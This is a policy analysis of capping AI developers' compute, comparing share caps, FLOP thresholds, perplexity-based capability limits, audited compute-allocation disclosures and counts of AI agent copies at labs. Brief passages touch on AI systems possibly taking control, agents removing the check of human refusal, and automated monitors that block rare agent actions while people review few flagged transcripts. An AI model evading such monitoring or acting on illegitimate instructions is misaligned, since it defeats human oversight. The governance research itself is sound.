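Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how tight this bottleneck was at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period, so labs should have shifted strongly towards compute if the two can replace each other. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how strongly they shifted. A value above 1 means compute and researchers are good substitutes,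 while a value near 0 means research needs them in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted a lab's raw compute. They then adjusted for the growing size of experiments, because a lab may have to test an idea on a model close in size to the largest ones to get a meaningful result. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the same data support opposite conclusions. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab and year, and many of the figures are guesses. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that the true proportion was much higher.

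Together, the two results imply that a cap on compute would restrain a lab most where a runaway lead is least likely. If research needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, automated researchers would soon run short of chips, so a runaway acceleration is unlikely. Each lab's compute would then largely determine how fast it can do research, so a cap would restrain the leader effectively. If researchers can stand in for compute, an acceleration is more plausible and a cap restrains a lab less, though compute would still matter because automated researchers need chips to run on.

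### Which discoveries would a cap have prevented?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimates how much compute it took to discover past software improvements. It lists 36 improvements to the main phase of training that were used in five open models, ending with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

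Many of the improvements took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 running at a quarter of its top speed could run them in under two days. Nine of the 36 improvements took hardly any operations because they only rearranged an existing calculation, though some of these needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of splitting a model among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

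Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 improvements would have been possible under a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s per researcher or company. Improvements are using more compute over time, however. Among those that took a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is still less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

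A cap set at 10 or 20 per cent of the world's compute would therefore have ruled out none of these discoveries. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would also use their compute more carefully, so his method probably overstates how much a cap would block. But he counted only the experiments that the papers reported. He left out failed attempts, later work to check that an idea holds up in much larger models, and improvements to reinforcement learning. He also measured whether a lab could make a discovery, not how soon it would. A lab that has to test ten ideas to find a good one will find it sooner if it can test all ten at once. The study is good evidence that a cap wouldn't stop software progress, but weak evidence about whether a cap would slow the leader.

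### When share is a good guide

Compute share predicts which labs will be near the frontier better than it predicts which of them will lead. Developers with a fifth or a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed behind, though by less than the formula implies. At the end of 2025, the five largest American labs were within a factor of three of one another in compute. When the gap is that small, differences in efficiency or a well-timed change of method can put a lab with less compute ahead.

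A cap would do most against a lab far larger than all the others, because the formula works best for large ratios. It would do much less against a lab whose advantage came from its methods. A lab with half its rival's compute needs software twice as efficient to match it. If software efficiency triples each year, that takes about eight months of discoveries that no other lab finds or copies. The lab could then pull ahead without using more chips, and a regulator watching compute shares would see no change.

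## Should the limit be a fixed amount of computation or a share of the total?

Governments that regulate AI developers by compute set a fixed threshold of FLOP per model, and none limits a developer's share of the world's total compute. The percentages in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule limited only where a company could put its compute. Under existing laws, a developer may exceed the threshold but then takes on duties, such as testing its model. Several proposed treaties would instead set a limit that nobody could exceed.

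### Numbers that bring duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Lawmakers chose the threshold to cover the most advanced models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, add smaller models that it considers risky, and accept a developer's argument that a larger model does not pose systemic risk.

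California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden introduced a reporting requirement at the same threshold in 2023, when no known model had reached it. The California law requires developers above the threshold to publish information about each new model and report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every year, a state department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

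In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would return to the 10^25 threshold but add a test of company size. According to Quartz, it would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Those developers would have to bring in an independent evaluator, and the government could block dangerous releases. Training a model as large as GPT-4 gets cheaper every year, and the size test would exempt a university that did so. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wants to review the criteria at least once a year. It eventually wants to replace compute with measured capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less and less compute.

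Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of regulating individual models. They argue that an AI system's abilities now come partly from the software around the model and the compute that runs it, so training compute is a poor guide to the risk. A cap on a company's share of compute has the same advantage, because it also applies to the company and doesn't depend on which of its models is dangerous.

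### Numbers nobody may pass

*Taking control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Their draft treaty from the same year leaves the signatories to agree on the number. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a higher training limit of 10^27 FLOP, along with a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a finished model. He wants to keep developers from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, while leaving them free to build narrower tools. He includes the speed limit because a developer can get more out of a finished model by running it on more chips. A machine running at that limit would need about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations.

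The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. They therefore want a halt in development that could last decades, during which people could keep using existing models.

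Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored building, either. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a quarter of their top 16-bit speed, they would take a month to do 10^22 operations and eight years to do 10^24. The limit on chips therefore makes the limit on training hard to break in secret, unless someone links many small clusters.

Some of these numbers are small compared with what a frontier developer has. The last column of the table gives the time OpenAI would have needed at the end of 2025 if it could have used all its chips on one model, running at a quarter of their top 16-bit speed.

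| FLOP | Rule or proposal | What happens above it | Time on all of OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 23 seconds |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues; Miotti and Wasil | Ban | 39 minutes |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; Anthropic's proposal | Duties | 6 hours |
| 10^26 | California | Duties | 3 days |
| 10^27 | Aguirre | Ban | 27 days |

### How each limit ages

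The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, setting a fixed threshold ten times higher gives it about 17 more months before the largest runs reach it. The largest runs that outsiders could estimate in 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and at the same rate the largest runs would reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 in about five months. The EU's threshold covered only a few models when lawmakers settled on it, but Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it by June 2025.

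Meanwhile, developers learn to do more with each FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP three years from now would match a run 27 times larger, or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, with today's methods.

These two trends are reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. Suppose a legislature chose 10^25 and wants to revise it three years later. If the duties are meant only for the leading models, it has to raise the threshold 125-fold, to 1.25 × 10^27, but if they are meant for every model as capable as the ones first covered, it has to lower the threshold 27-fold, to 3.7 × 10^23. The first number is more than 3,000 times the second. A regulator told to keep the threshold up to date, but not told its purpose, would not know whether to raise or lower it.

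A computation limit meant to ban dangerous models has to fall over time. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the slow end, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match what a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP achieves today after nearly six years, and at the fast end after about 18 months. The signatories could keep lowering the limit, but even at the threefold rate it would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can do that much in a month. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and the scheme would break down if a single consumer graphics card became enough to train a dangerous model.

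Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under these rules, since the estimates of past progress come from a period when large companies were spending heavily to improve it. No one knows how much more slowly, and how well a ban with a fixed ceiling would work depends on that rate.

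A cap set as a share of the total needs none of these revisions. A 20 per cent cap on ownership would have let a company own 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the world's total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the same cap would allow about 13 million a year later and 44 million a year after that. But a share cap does not slow any company down. Running at the same quarter of top speed, 4 million H100-equivalents can perform nearly 8 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. A company within the cap could therefore have trained a model with about fifteen times the compute of the largest known run, and about eight times what Aguirre would allow anybody.

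### Limiting a share of the company's own compute

One kind of percentage limit does slow a developer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a developer's own compute that goes to making its AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and the company uses much of the freed compute to serve customers. Developers would log every job their chips run, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. Research that helped both safety and capability would count as capability research.

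Cutting capability research from 66 per cent of the company's compute to 20 per cent reduces the compute it gets by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, then after about a year capability research will have as much compute as it had before the cut. A regulator who wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage.

Limiting capability research to a share of each company's compute also does not change the balance between companies. In the invented industry, Lab C (20 units) and Lab D (5 units) could both cut capability research to a fifth of their compute, and C would still have four times as much for it. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat a simple version of their audit. They argue that extra checks could reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

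### What the limits reward

A cap of *s* on each actor's share of the compute can be met only if there are at least 1/*s* actors. With four actors and a 20 per cent cap, at least one is always over the limit. Scrapping chips wouldn't help, because it would also shrink the total.

A 20 per cent cap on shares requires at least five owners. That is no problem when the total includes all the world's AI compute, which has a great many owners. But if the total includes only frontier developers, and there are five of them, the cap would force them to hold exactly equal shares, and if one closed, the others could not all comply. A cap on this narrower total would have to be looser, perhaps 30 or 35 per cent. At the end of 2025, a cap at that level would have affected nobody, since OpenAI had the largest share at 28 per cent.

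A cap also has no effect until somebody reaches it. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, its share of about 11 per cent at the end of 2025 would take about two years to reach a cap of 20 per cent. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, so other actors would have to add four chips for every one it added. A leader at its cap would therefore have a reason to help others buy chips, for instance by lending them money or signing contracts to sell them its own. That might spread compute more widely, but it would also speed up the whole industry. If everybody else agreed to stop building, the leader would have to stop too.

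Companies could also get around a share cap by cooperating. Two labs with 15 per cent each could exchange research results and models, and neither would break a 20 per cent limit unless the law counted them together. Such alliances become more useful as the cap gets tighter. A ceiling on each training run gives less reason to pool chips, because a joint run has to stay under the same ceiling. But one lab could train a model up to the ceiling and let another lab train on that model's answers. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act partly close this gap by counting compute that a developer uses to generate training data.

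A ceiling equalises the size of the biggest runs but little else. If Lab C and Lab D can both carry out the largest legal run, C still has 15 more units for experiments and customers. Final training runs take only a small part of a leading lab's research compute, so a ceiling that limited only those runs would barely affect the leader's experiments or the private methods they produce. A ceiling as low as 10^24 would also cover many experiments.

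Low ceilings, however, protect companies that already have large models. Scher and colleagues would allow companies to go on running existing models, the largest of which used hundreds of times more training compute than any new model could. A newcomer would have to match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP using only 10^24 FLOP and approved methods, so the owners of the older models could keep their position for as long as the halt lasted. The signatories could address this by requiring those owners to license the models to anyone on equal terms, but that would be a rule about market power, separate from the ceiling.

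Thresholds that only bring duties can also favour large companies, because a company with billions in revenue can easily cover the cost of an audit. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules written in its favour. The size test in Anthropic's 2026 proposal partly answers that charge, since it would exempt small developers. But a company with just under $500 million in AI revenue, or one planning a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would still have a reason to stay below the thresholds.

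### Limits on capability

Compute limits are attractive because a developer knows how much compute a run will take before it begins. But governments fear the finished system, so some proposals would limit that directly. One is *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers could pass each of a series of capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

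Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed capability thresholds the same day. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law that would, among other things, slow the development of the most powerful models. Amodei considered limiting the compute that companies devote to making models more capable, which is close to what Dean and Larsen propose, but he preferred to block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes, a government agency would set the levels, and he gives no values. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports on a stricter bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

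OpenAI has come closest to naming a unit. It suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. Its logarithm is the loss from the previous section. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a log scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further big changes between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50 per cent.

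A large advantage of a perplexity limit over a FLOP limit is that it doesn't become looser when a developer finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a comment in which a METR researcher, speaking for himself, made much the same point. Developers can also measure the loss during a run, so they could stop at the limit, which they cannot easily do with a test of a skill such as hacking.

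Pachocki acknowledges, though, that reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same on this measure. If governments had set the limit at GPT-4's score in 2023, OpenAI could have released almost everything it built until late 2025.

Scores also can't yet be compared between companies, because they depend on the text used for the test. OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code. The scaling formula that Gundlach and colleagues use describes more general text and never goes below 1.7, so even GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 would be impossible under it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI raised the same objection about comparing labs. Testing every company's models on the same secret text would help, but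 examiners would have to correct for the different ways companies split text into tokens.

Developers now compete for good test scores, but under a limit, a bad score would let them go on training. A lab could leave the kind of text used in the test out of its training data, and get a model that scored badly but was strong elsewhere. A perplexity limit would therefore need the "other evaluations" that OpenAI mentions, and examiners would need access to the training data.

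Pachocki adds that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Any first limit he or a regulator might pick would have the same uncertainty, and he has not picked one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found he also doesn't specify what the safety milestone is, how to measure it or who would check. Perplexity is not scaled to human ability, so it cannot by itself show how far a model is ahead of people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

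### Choosing and combining limits

A fixed FLOP threshold is good enough for finding the models that need testing. It can be rather inaccurate without doing much harm, because a developer whose model didn't need testing loses only some time and money. A ban needs a more accurate limit, since a mistake either blocks useful models or lets a dangerous one through. If measurement improves, capability is the better basis for a ban. Until then, a low compute ceiling with restrictions on research is cruder but easier to define. A share cap is meant instead to keep any one actor from holding too much of the means to build AI, however capable everyone's AI becomes.

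A capability limit and a share cap could each make up for the other's weaknesses. Under the previous section's assumptions, Lab C's fourfold advantage in compute gives it a lead of about six months over Lab D. If a capability limit stopped C for six months, D would catch up. But C could spend those months buying chips, and once the limit rose, it could train a far larger model than D. A share cap on compute use would prevent that by keeping C from expanding faster than the industry while it waited.

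The law would also have to settle who may exceed the old limit first when a limit rises. If each developer could do so as soon as its own safeguards were good enough, C might qualify months before D, and the law would then hold back C's closest rival. The law could instead raise the limit for everyone at once, after at least two developers have qualified. It could also make the first developer to qualify share its safety methods with the rest.

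## How much power comes from running AI models rather than training them?

A developer barred from training a better model can still run its existing models on every chip it owns or rents. Several plans to limit training deliberately allow this, including the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed building a pause of about ten years into the hardware, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Chipmakers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models efficiently but are of little practical use for training new ones.

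During such a pause, an actor's power over AI would depend largely on how many chips it had. In the invented industry from the first section, suppose that Lab C and Lab D had equally good models when training stopped. C has 20 units of compute and D has 5, so C could run four copies of its model for each one D ran.

A ceiling on training also lets research continue. Lifland (2026) warns of a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. If a government only delays a developer's training runs, the developer's staff and AI systems keep finding better methods. Progress may then come in a burst when the government approves the next run.

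Developers also move compute quickly when a rule blocks one use of it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models used 59 per cent fewer chips, but reinforcement learning on other models expanded and offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

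### Counting copies

Once a developer has trained a model, it can run many copies at the same time. A copy here means one instance of the model working on its own task. Copies don't each need their own chips, because a group of chips that holds the model can work on many answers in turn. The relevant figure is the average amount of compute that each copy takes up:

number of copies = inference compute / compute per copy

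No developer publishes both numbers, but a rough estimate is possible for OpenAI. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of its compute that year went to inference, and applying that share gives roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference.

The compute each copy uses has to be estimated from prices. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they worked for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* gives Amazon's price for an hour on one H100 as $5.97 in October 2026. At that price, each agent was using about 3.8 H100s.

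Dividing 870,000 by 3.8 gives about 230,000 copies. Each can work three eight-hour shifts a day, so together they would do about 690,000 human workdays every day.

An agent's hour may be worth more or less than a person's. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. If each researcher worked 40 hours, an agent-hour achieved about 42 per cent as much as a human hour, and OpenAI's 230,000 copies would do the work of about 290,000 people. These figures probably understate the agents' ability, because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. However, they come from a single task with a clear score, which suits agents.

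The price inputs are weak too. Amazon's price is for customers who book small blocks of chips at short notice. OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025, spread over a fleet that more than quadrupled during the year, works out to only about $2 per H100-equivalent hour. At that price, the same $22.50 rents about 11 H100s. But the $18,000 may also cover the agents' experiments, in which case each copy needs fewer chips.

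AI use by OpenAI's staff gives another estimate of the cost. In mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940. OpenAI's research staff used about 25 agent-hours (3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays) for each human workday, so an agent-hour cost at least $38. This figure includes any profit OpenAI builds into its prices.

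The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Copies | Eight-hour workdays per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230,000 | 690,000 |
| Low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's compute | 166,000 | 500,000 |
| High end of the range | 290,000 | 870,000 |
| An H100-hour costs $2 | 77,000 | 230,000 |
| An agent-hour costs $38 | 137,000 | 410,000 |
| Half of the $22.50 pays for experiments | 460,000 | 1,390,000 |

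OpenAI could run about 33,000 copies if all the assumptions are unfavourable and about 580,000 if all are favourable. Uncertainty about chips matters much less than uncertainty about how much compute each copy needs. Both estimates assume that OpenAI would use all its inference compute for agents, which would mean shutting out ChatGPT's users.

The possible number of copies grows quickly. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce rises three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens seems to rise about tenfold. If OpenAI's capacity grew only as fast as the world's, and each copy kept producing tokens at the same rate, 230,000 copies would become 690,000 to 920,000 in a year. But better models may use more tokens. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord expects that the first models to match human abilities will have less impact if developers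 get better results mainly by using more compute for each answer, partly because few people could afford to run many copies.

### AI workers inside the developers

AI developers already, in effect, employ large numbers of agents. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that number held around the clock, the agents worked the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour workdays each day. If each agent used 3.8 H100s, together they would have used about 113,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. They may have used less, since an agent waiting for an experiment to finish needs hardly any compute.

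Anthropic also rated how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale devised by Epoch AI. In August Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. For more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without human involvement.

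At OpenAI, the total working time of agents overtook that of the human research staff around June 2026. But in the six months to July, among the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in over half. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

These counts are weak evidence of how much faster research is going. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the true gain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of its AI progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees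 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. When one step has to wait for another, running extra copies of a model helps less than speeding up the work.

Still, 30,000 agents could matter for power even if they sped up research only modestly. An organisation that wants to do something illegitimate usually needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Agents that follow instructions remove part of that check. They also need few people to oversee them. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action its agents take and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them.

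Outsiders know all this only because the companies chose to publish it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on automating AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". The figures also don't show which company has more AI labour, because Anthropic counted the agents working on one platform at one moment, while OpenAI compared agents' hours with people's.

Developers say even less about how they divide their compute. The even split used above for OpenAI is an outside estimate, and research took a larger share in 2024. Anthropic has published part of its breakdown, reporting that about 6 per cent of its research and development compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much compute as training.

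### Rules on what the compute is for

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government set minimum shares of a developer's compute for harmless uses. In its August example, at least 70 per cent would have to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent would have to go to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running the company's own research agents. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the shares. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the minimums.

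Publishing the results is meant to spare auditors from deciding which research is really about safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with all its competitors. But the company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so researchers would learn less about its real models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a share of around 5 per cent, allow some exceptions, and raise the share once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress.

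They offer a simpler alternative to the minimum shares. A company could use a model to help with its AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The company would then be selling each model to the public before it could use that model for its own research, rather than keeping its best model to itself.

In November Dean and Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, shifted the emphasis from customer minimums to the cap on capability research described in the previous section. The audited disclosures behind it would take three steps:

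1. The company logs every job its chips run, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and who started the job. For some jobs it also records the model and the data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit and classifies the jobs, using both AI and people. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, its method and its estimate of the error, along with descriptions of a random sample of the projects it classified as something else.

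Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that punishes false reports, such as their financial disclosures.

The table shows the example disclosure they give, the same company under a 20 per cent cap, and the August minimums.

| Use of compute | Example disclosure | Same company, 20 per cent cap | August plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | At least 70% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% | Not listed |
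| Capability research | 64% | 19% | About 5% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% | Not listed |
| Other research, mainly on safety | 4% | 11% | At least 25% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | Not listed |

The 2 per cent of customer work that feeds into training counts towards the cap, because a developer can use its customers' conversations to improve the next model. The numbers are invented for illustration. A developer like OpenAI, which already uses about half its compute to serve customers, would need a much smaller increase to reach 70 per cent than the company in the first column.

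Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, by about a year. That fits the earlier calculation for a 20 per cent cap. A cut from 66 to 15 per cent is a 4.4-fold reduction, which a company would make up in about 15 months at the same growth rate. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a large cut sets a developer back less than one might expect, because compute has diminishing returns.

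Dean and Larsen published quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail. They consider the basic version of the audit too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to misreport. They hope to reach a 6 per cent error with extra checks. If that means six points of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might actually be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Capability research also has no precise definition, though they think a loose one is enough as long as work classified as something else can't add much to capability.

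Lifland and colleagues see another problem with a constant percentage. It gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time would be most valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems are good enough to help with safety. They would prefer to limit the risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors. They concede, though, that a government could more easily abuse such judgments to punish a company it disliked, because a limit on compute applies to every company alike.

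The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would wait until automated research crossed a set danger threshold, then give companies incentives to move compute from the riskiest research to serving customers, building applications or making automation safer. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes several layers of limits on research compute and a tax on deploying models above a certain capability, so customers would pay more for the strongest ones. Besides the speed limit on running models discussed earlier, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that stop unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission.

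### Who would control the copies?

A customer minimum would shift a great deal of AI labour from developers to their customers. With the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and 3.8 H100s per copy, the August minimum would leave at least 320,000 copies working for customers and at most 23,000 for OpenAI's capability research. Rival companies, universities, newspapers and government departments could all use the same model. The rule that limits research to older models would help them further, because for nine months they could use a new model in ways its developer could not. Competitors could also read the published safety research.

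But the developer would still own the model, set the price, write the terms of use and decide which version customers got. A minimum share doesn't restrict who the customers are, so a company could meet it by selling nearly all of the 70 per cent to one partner. The sales would also bring in money for more chips, and under a percentage rule more chips would mean more compute for the developer's own research.

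Access can also end suddenly. *The Last Enclosure* (Perera, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by users' nationality. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the order. A customer running an open-weight model on its own chips would have kept access, although such models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

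Customers' copies are a check on the developer only while it keeps running them, and it could also cut customers off for its own reasons. It could break the rule and switch the customers' 70 per cent to its own research, much as an owner could take back leased chips under a cap. Lifland and colleagues see a similar danger in international agreements, where compute that developers had kept away from capability research could produce very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

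Legislators could make access to AI models harder to withdraw by requiring developers to license their models to several independent cloud companies, on equal terms, for long periods. Each company would run its copy on its own chips, so the developer could not turn off every copy or take the chips back. A separation law would make these hosts more independent by barring them from owning a developer. But a government could still order all the hosts to cut off access, and each additional host gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

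Under the proposal, manufacturers could set the inference-only chips to run only approved models. Whoever approved the models would then decide which companies could sell advanced AI for a decade. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn against this kind of outcome, a new regulatory system that people could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

Customer minimums would also be useful alongside a compute-share cap. Unlike a training ceiling, a cap on use covers running models as well as training them, so it would limit how many copies a developer could run. But a developer at its cap would have a reason to neglect its customers. Suppose a 20 per cent cap held Lab C to 20 units, 10 of which served customers. C could then expand its research only by taking compute from them. A 70 per cent minimum would reserve 14 units for customers and leave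 C 6 for everything else.

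## Can the same caps be applied to states as to firms?

A uniform cap could work for firms but not for states, because one state already holds most of the world's AI compute. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. A 2025 count of more than 500 AI supercomputers found a similar split, with about 5 per cent in the European Union. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* puts the United States' share of advanced AI clusters at almost three-quarters in May 2025.

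Newer ownership figures are more lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that the seven largest American owners together held about 78 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent.

A country's firms can use chips that they don't own and that are located abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on American and Chinese AI, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, on American chips that export controls keep out of China. The controls cover the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. A cap on the chips located in China would miss this compute too. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper came out in May.

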